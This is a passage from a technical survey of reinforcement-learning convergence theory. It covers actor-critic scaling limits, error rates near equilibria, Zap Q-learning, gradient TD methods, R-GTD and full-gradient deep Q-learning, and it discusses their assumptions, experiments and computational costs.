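Lam and colleagues prove that, in the limiting equations, the critic converges to the true values of the current policy and the gradient of the actor's expected reward goes to zero. The result holds for every γ below 1. It also describes the end of training, while most finite-time results guarantee only that the gradient is small at some unknown point during the run.

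A policy can be poor even when the gradient is zero. The gradient with respect to the actor's output for an action has the probability of choosing that action as a factor. If the actor almost never chooses the best action, the gradient for that action is therefore close to zero, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

The actor also clips the critic's predictions to the range from 0 to 2/(1−γ) before using them, to keep its updates bounded. The paper allows rewards as low as −1, so two actions can both have negative values, and clipping at 0 would erase the difference between them. Adding 1 to every reward solves this without changing which policy is best, and the range of possible true values then matches the clipping range exactly.

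### Between the two scalings

One can also divide the sum over hidden units by N^β, with β between ½ and 1. The fixed-kernel regime corresponds to β = ½ and the mean-field regime to β = 1. Georgoudios and colleagues analyse actor-critic learners for values of β between these two, using step sizes proportional to N^(2β−2) so that the predictions change at the same speed for every β.

For every β strictly between ½ and 1, the predictions of both networks converge to the solution of the same pair of limiting equations, and the distribution of the weights doesn't move in the limit, as under the 1/√N scaling (β = ½). Among scalings with β from ½ to 1, features keep moving as N grows only at β = 1.

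For finite N, however, β matters a great deal. Georgoudios and colleagues expand the predictions in powers of N. Apart from the limit itself, the expansion contains terms that come from the movement of the weights, the largest of which has size N^(β−1), and a random term of size N^(½−β) that comes from the random initial weights. For N = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, the sizes are:

| β | Effect of moving weights, N^(β−1) | Effect of random initial weights, N^(½−β) |
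| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.025 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The expansion covers only values of β strictly between the first and last rows. The larger of the two effects is smallest at β = ¾, and the random term alone is smallest as β approaches 1. N^(½−β) is the typical size of the random term, although the paper calls it the variance. The variance in the usual sense scales as its square, N^(1−2β). The noise from the agent's path is of size N^(−½), so for every β below 1 the initial weights are the main source of randomness in wide networks.

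The experiments used a small forest management problem, in which an agent decides each year whether to cut a forest or let it grow, and a fire may destroy the forest. The discount factor was 0.7, each network had 10,000 hidden units, and Georgoudios and colleagues trained 100 pairs of networks for each β. Both the policy and the reward converged fastest near β = 1, and the spread between runs fell steadily as β rose from ½ to 1.

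The expansion alone would not predict the faster convergence, because the effect of moving weights is largest near β = 1. Georgoudios and colleagues suggest that this effect fades quickly during training, which leaves the random term as the main error. The problem has only three states and two actions in its standard form, so each network had more than a thousand hidden units for every value it had to learn. Practical networks usually have far fewer units than states to tell apart, and the experiments do not test whether a β near 1 is still best for such networks.

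## Can the equation be chosen first and the algorithm built from it?

Every analysis so far started with an algorithm and derived its limiting equation, which was often slow, unstable or prone to circling. One can instead start with an equation that behaves well and look for an algorithm that follows it. The linear approximation of the equation near its equilibrium shows how much this could improve even learners that already converge.

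### The speed of a stable learner

Near an equilibrium θ⋆, a smooth averaged update is almost linear:

h(θ) ≈ H (θ − θ⋆)

Here H is the matrix of derivatives of h, with one row and one column per weight. The equilibrium is stable if every eigenvalue of H has a negative real part. An error along an eigenvector whose eigenvalue has real part −ρ shrinks as e^(−ρt). Since t is about log n for steps of 1/n, the error shrinks as n^(−ρ) and its square as n^(−2ρ). The squared error from sampling noise cannot shrink faster than 1/n, so the total squared error shrinks at the slower of these two rates.

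By the eigenvalue test, the mean squared error falls as 1/n if every eigenvalue of H has a real part below −½. Chen and colleagues explain in their paper on Zap Q-learning that if some eigenvalue has a real part −ρ above −½ and the noise acts in its direction, the error falls no faster than n^(−2ρ).

Tabular Q-learning fails the test for every γ above ½ when each entry's step size is 1 divided by the number of visits to it. If every entry is too high by 1, every target is too high by γ, so the average TD error at each entry is −(1−γ). The entries' errors therefore all shrink at the same rate, which makes −(1−γ) an eigenvalue in every environment, and no eigenvalue is closer to zero.

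At γ = 0.99 the mean squared error therefore falls no faster than n^(−0.02), the same slow pace as for the one-state learner, and halving it takes about 2⁵⁰ (roughly 10¹⁵) times as many steps. This may do less harm in practice, because the error that shrinks slowly is the same for every entry and so doesn't change which action looks best.

### Larger steps and averaging

Using steps of g/n multiplies every eigenvalue by g, so passing the test requires g > 1/(2(1−γ)), which is 50 at γ = 0.99. A larger gain also magnifies the noise. For noise with variance 1 in a direction with eigenvalue −ρ, n times the mean squared error tends to g²/(2gρ − 1). The table compares the slowest direction at γ = 0.99 with a direction of eigenvalue −1. Both directions occur if the agent jumps at random between two states.

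| Gain g | Eigenvalue −0.01 | Eigenvalue −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | no 1/n rate | 1 |
| 60 | 18,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 52,600 | 500 |

A gain of 100 is best for the slow direction, but it makes the variance in the fast direction 50 times larger than necessary. The early steps are also far too large in the fast direction, where steps of 100/n turn an initial error of 1 into about 5 × 10²⁸ after 50 updates, before later steps cancel it.

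Borkar and colleagues recommend steps of 1/n^s, with s between ½ and 1, and averaging the weights. For such steps, they prove that the mean squared error of the latest weights is about a(n) times a covariance matrix Σ that solves

HΣ + ΣHᵀ + S = 0

where S is the long-run covariance of the noise at the equilibrium. The ½ has gone from the test, so it is enough for the eigenvalues to have negative real parts. Averaging reaches the smallest possible error covariance, as an earlier section noted, and n times that covariance tends to H⁻¹S(H⁻¹)ᵀ.

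For the one-state learner with γ = 0.99 and reward variance 1, this minimum is 10,000. No method can do better, because the true value is 100 times the mean reward, so any error in estimating that mean is also multiplied by 100.

The average can take a long time to reach this limit. Suppose the one-state learner starts at 0, the true value is 100, and s is 0.6. After a million updates, noise alone would leave an error of about 0.1, but the poor early estimates leave the average too low by about 3.3. Averaging only the second half of the run cuts this shortfall to about 0.4.

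The theorem also assumes that h has continuous derivatives and that the data come from a process that doesn't depend on the weights. It therefore covers TD learning for a fixed policy with linear features, but not an agent whose behaviour changes as it learns. The max in Q-learning's target violates the smoothness assumption because it puts kinks in h. Averaging doesn't help a learner that circles or diverges.

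### An equation in which all errors fade at the same rate

The ideal gain is a matrix, −H⁻¹, which speeds up each direction by exactly the amount it needs. If we use the derivatives at the current weights instead of those at the equilibrium, the limiting equation becomes the Newton-Raphson flow:

dθ/dt = −H(θ)⁻¹ h(θ)

By the chain rule, h itself changes at the rate H(θ) dθ/dt = −h. Hence

h(θ(t)) = e^(−t) h(θ(0))

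After ten units of algorithm time, the averaged update is less than 0.005 per cent of its original size, whatever the discount factor, environment or network.

Economists introduced this flow, and the mathematician Stephen Smale analysed it in 1976 in work on how prices adjust. Adithya Devraj and Sean Meyn applied it to Q-learning with tables in 2017. Chen and colleagues extended it to nonlinear predictions in 2020. They say they use the o.d.e. method in the opposite direction from usual, starting with the equation and designing an algorithm from it.

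A slow target network already does part of this. With linear features, it multiplies h by G⁻¹, where G is the average outer product of the features. G⁻¹ equals −H⁻¹ if we ignore how the weights affect the targets.

The flow changes the fate of the badly behaved learners from earlier sections:

| Learner | Ordinary limiting equation | Newton-Raphson flow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two states, only the first updated, γ = 0.9 | The weight doubles every 0.87 units of time | The weight goes to 0, the correct value |
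| Spiral on the three-state ring | The predictions go to infinity | The predictions go to 0, the correct value |
| One weight, actions chosen by coin toss | 5 is unstable and −0.87 is stable | Both are stable |
| Circling learner | The predictions circle forever | The predictions stay as wrong as they were |

For the two-state learner, h is 0.8θ, so the flow is dθ/dt = −θ. On the spiral, h is proportional to e^(2gθ), where g again measures how fast the spiral widens. The flow moves the weight at the constant speed 1/(2g) back towards the centre, and the length of the predictions shrinks as e^(−t/2).

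The learner that explores by coin toss shows a limit of the approach. Under the flow, every start above 0 converges to the correct weight, 5, but every start below 0 still converges to the other root, where the agent prefers the action that earns −4. Newton's method is designed to find a zero of h, whether the policy there is good or bad.

For the circling learner, the flow shrinks the averaged update h at the intended rate, but the predictions never improve. Once the weights are more than a distance of 1 from the centre, lengthening them makes the gradient smaller and leaves the predictions unchanged. The flow therefore pushes the weights straight outwards, and their length grows as e^t.

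### From the flow to Zap Q-learning

H(θ) may have no inverse, so Zap Q-learning aims for a regularised version:

dθ/dt = −[εI + HᵀH]⁻¹ Hᵀ h

Here ε is a small positive constant and H is taken at the current θ. The squared length of h never increases along this equation, which makes it a Lyapunov function. A solution can stop only where Hᵀh = 0, and at such a point h is zero or H has no inverse.

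The algorithm has to estimate H from data. For one transition, the derivative of the update δ∇Q is

∇Q(x, a) [γ∇Q(x′, a′) − ∇Q(x, a)]ᵀ + δ∇²Q(x, a)

where a′ is the action with the highest prediction in x′, and ∇²Q is the matrix of second derivatives. Zap Q-learning keeps a running average Ĥ of these matrices and inserts it in the regularised formula to scale each update of the weights. The step sizes for Ĥ shrink more slowly than those for the weights, so Ĥ has time to settle near H(θ) while the weights barely move. For example, the weights can use steps of 1/n and the matrix steps of 1/n^0.85.

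The constant ε must not be too large. In the linearised recursion, the error covariance exceeds the minimum by an amount proportional to ε², provided ε is smaller than the smallest eigenvalue of HᵀH. For the one-state learner at γ = 0.99, this condition is ε < 0.0001.

The convergence theorem covers finitely many states and actions. It assumes that

- a fixed policy gathers the data, and these have one long-run distribution
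- the predictions are smooth in the weights, and neither they nor the updates change too abruptly
- the length of h(θ) grows without limit as the weights do
- Hᵀh is nonzero wherever h is nonzero, including for every matrix that can serve as H at a kink
- the weights stay bounded

Then h(θ(n)) goes to zero with probability one. If h also has only one root, the weights converge to it.

The proof is harder than the usual tracking argument because H jumps when the greedy action in some state changes, so the flow is discontinuous even though h is continuous. Chen and colleagues used differential inclusions as a guide and showed that h(θ(n)) shares enough properties with h along the flow to go to zero. They did not establish that the weights track the flow in the usual sense.

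The assumptions exclude ε-greedy exploration and, in their usual form, most neural networks. If a network with tanh units has zero output weights, every prediction stays at zero and h stays bounded however large the hidden weights grow, which violates the third assumption. This is the assumption that rules out the circling learner. A unique root is also implausible, because swapping two hidden units gives different weights that compute the same function, so roots normally come in groups. With linear features, the conditions are much easier to meet, and the paper also gives conditions that guarantee the weights stay bounded.

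### Experiments and the cost of the matrix

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on Mountain Car, Acrobot and CartPole, three small control tasks from OpenAI Gym. In Mountain Car, the agent rocks a weak car back and forth to get it up a hill. Each setting had 50 runs, each starting from random weights.

| Task | Hidden layers | Longest episode | Random actions | Better step sizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
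| Mountain Car | 6 and 3 units, up to 16 and 8 | 200 steps | 40% | Constant |
| Acrobot | Three layers, up to 24, 16 and 8 units | 200 steps | 40% | Constant |
| CartPole | Three layers, up to 30, 24 and 16 units | 1,000 steps | 20% | Shrinking |

The learners converged quickly across these network sizes. For each task, the smallest network reported is also the smallest that worked reliably. The aim was to test stability, not to get the best score. The paper doesn't compare the learners with ordinary deep Q-learning, so it doesn't show how much the matrix helped.

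The experiments also differ from the setting of the theorem. The agents explored ε-greedily, and their networks used leaky ReLU units, which are not smooth. The algorithm dropped the second-derivative term to save computation, and this did not affect performance. Most of the runs with constant step sizes used 0.005 for the weights and 0.5 for the matrix. The matrix estimate therefore moved halfway to each new sample and mostly reflected the last few, whereas the flow assumes a settled average.

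The largest CartPole network has 1,341 weights, so its matrix has 1.8 million entries. Every update revises all of them, and each inversion takes work proportional to the cube of the number of weights. Inverting only once every 50 updates worked as well as inverting every time, which reduces the computation but doesn't change how it grows with the number of weights. For a network with a million weights, the matrix would have 10¹² entries and fill four terabytes at four bytes each, and one inversion would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the inversion may rule out some applications.

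### Gradient TD methods

A cheaper way to get a well-behaved equation is gradient descent on a quantity that is zero where h is zero. GQ-learning, which Hamid Maei and colleagues introduced in 2010, uses ½hᵀG⁻¹h for linear features. Its equation is

dθ/dt = −Hᵀ G⁻¹ h

It needs no matrix. Write φ for the features of the current state and action, and φ′ for those of the next state and its best action. A second list of weights, v, learns on a faster time scale to predict the TD error from the features:

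- v ← v + c(n) [δ − φᵀv] φ
- θ ← θ + a(n) [δφ − γ(φᵀv) φ′]

Here c(n) is the step size for v, which settles near G⁻¹h. The extra term in the update of θ supplies the part of the gradient that the semi-gradient omits. It also avoids the double-sampling problem, because v comes from many earlier transitions rather than from the current x′.

The loss rules out cycles, but the algorithm is slow. Near the equilibrium, the equation's matrix is −HᵀG⁻¹H, which in effect squares the eigenvalues of H. For the one-state learner, the rate falls from 1 − γ to (1 − γ)². Chen and colleagues prove that with a table, some eigenvalue is always at least this close to zero. At γ = 0.99, a 1/n rate therefore needs a gain above 5,000, compared with 50 for ordinary Q-learning. Without a gain, halving the mean squared error takes at least 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ times as many steps. This matches the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's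 general warning that turning a system of equations into a minimisation problem squares its condition number.

In 2008, Richard Sutton and colleagues introduced gradient TD (GTD), the first of a family of methods for evaluating one policy from another's data. They added GTD2 in 2009. TDC, the corrected method from the section on actor-critic learners, belongs to the same family. These methods converge with linear features on off-policy data, and later in 2009 some of the same researchers extended the theory to any smooth function of the weights. GQ-learning adapted the methods for control.

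The usual proofs for GTD and GTD2 need H to have an inverse. In the two-state example, H is 2γ − 1, so the assumption fails at γ = ½, where every weight is an equilibrium. Na and Lee (2026), in *R-GTD*, remove this assumption by minimising

(c/2) hᵀG⁻¹h + ½ × average squared prediction

The constant c sets how much the Bellman equation counts relative to the penalty. The sum has a single minimum whether or not H has an inverse. The algorithm's three lists of weights follow the equation of a saddle-point problem, with descent in two and ascent in the third. A known theorem shows that solutions of this equation converge from every starting point, and the Borkar-Meyn theorem extends the result to the noisy algorithm. The proof assumes independent samples and linear features.

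R-GTD's penalty shifts the solution, but less harmfully than the ridge penalty on a target network. In the earlier example with γ = 0.99, a reward of −0.98 and a correct weight of 1, the ridge penalty gave a weight of −49 or −0.96. R-GTD settles at 0.49 with c = 1 and at 0.99 with c = 100.

However, the bias is severe when H is small. For the one-state learner at γ = 0.99 with a mean reward of 1, the true value is 100, but R-GTD settles at about 0.01 with c = 1 and at only 50 with c = 10,000. Na and Lee prove that the distance from the GTD2 solution shrinks in proportion to 1/c when H has an inverse. When H has no inverse, R-GTD's solution approaches, as c grows, the GTD2 solution that has no component in the directions H maps to zero.

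The main experiment on R-GTD used a problem in which H was almost singular, with a smallest singular value of about 10⁻¹³, and values of c between 0.2 and 1. Over 30 runs, R-GTD removed the part of the starting weights that H maps almost to zero, and it converged more stably than two earlier regularised methods.

### Full-gradient deep Q-learning

Avrachenkov and colleagues apply the same idea directly to deep Q-learning. Their full-gradient version restores the missing term in the update:

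θ ← θ + a(n) δ̄ [∇Q(x, a; θ) − γ∇max Q(x′, ·; θ)]

Here δ̄ is the average TD error over stored transitions that began with the same state and action. The limiting equation is gradient descent on the average squared Bellman error, so the loss serves as a Lyapunov function. The convergence theorem shows that the weights reach a critical point of this loss, though the point may differ from run to run. The theorem applies to data from a fixed policy, so it does not cover an agent that becomes greedier as it learns.

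Leaving out the averaging in δ̄ changes the values the learner settles at. For the machine from the first section under its best policy, the correct values are 1.6 and 0.8. A learner that stores these values in a table, updates both entries equally often and descends the squared TD error of single transitions settles at 1.56 and 0.81. This loss includes the variance of the target, which is smaller when the values of the possible next states are closer together, so the learner pulls those values towards each other. Averaging over repeated visits to the same state removes the error, but in a noisy environment with continuous states, an agent hardly ever visits exactly the same state twice.

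Following the correct gradient can lead to worse predictions than following the semi-gradient. In the deep Q-learning section's example of an agent that alternates between states A and B, the full-gradient learner converges to the minimum of the Bellman loss, where its predictions are worse than at the semi-gradient's equilibrium.

Full-gradient learning is also slow. When values are stored in a table, it has the same limiting equation as GQ-learning, so some errors shrink at a rate of at most (1−γ)² per unit of algorithm time.

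In experiments, though, Avrachenkov and colleagues found that the method performed better than deep Q-learning on a small forest management problem and on CartPole. Both tasks avoid the sampling problem. The forest has few enough states for repeated visits, and CartPole's physics is deterministic, so one next state is enough. Pagare, Borkar and Avrachenkov (2023), in *Full Gradient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Average-Reward Criterion*, extended the method to long-run average reward and observed faster convergence than with ordinary deep Q-learning across several tasks, including restless bandits, in which an agent repeatedly decides which of several changing processes to attend to.

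### Use in large-scale training

None of these designs appears to be part of current large-scale training. Zap Q-learning's matrix makes it impractical for large networks, and its published tests use at most 1,341 weights. The theory of R-GTD covers only linear features. Full-gradient deep Q-learning needs little more computation per update than ordinary deep Q-learning, but its published results come from small problems. Much of today's large-scale reinforcement learning also fine-tunes language models with policy-gradient methods, many of which learn no Q-function.

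Work on gradient TD for deep networks continues. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) combines it with eligibility traces.
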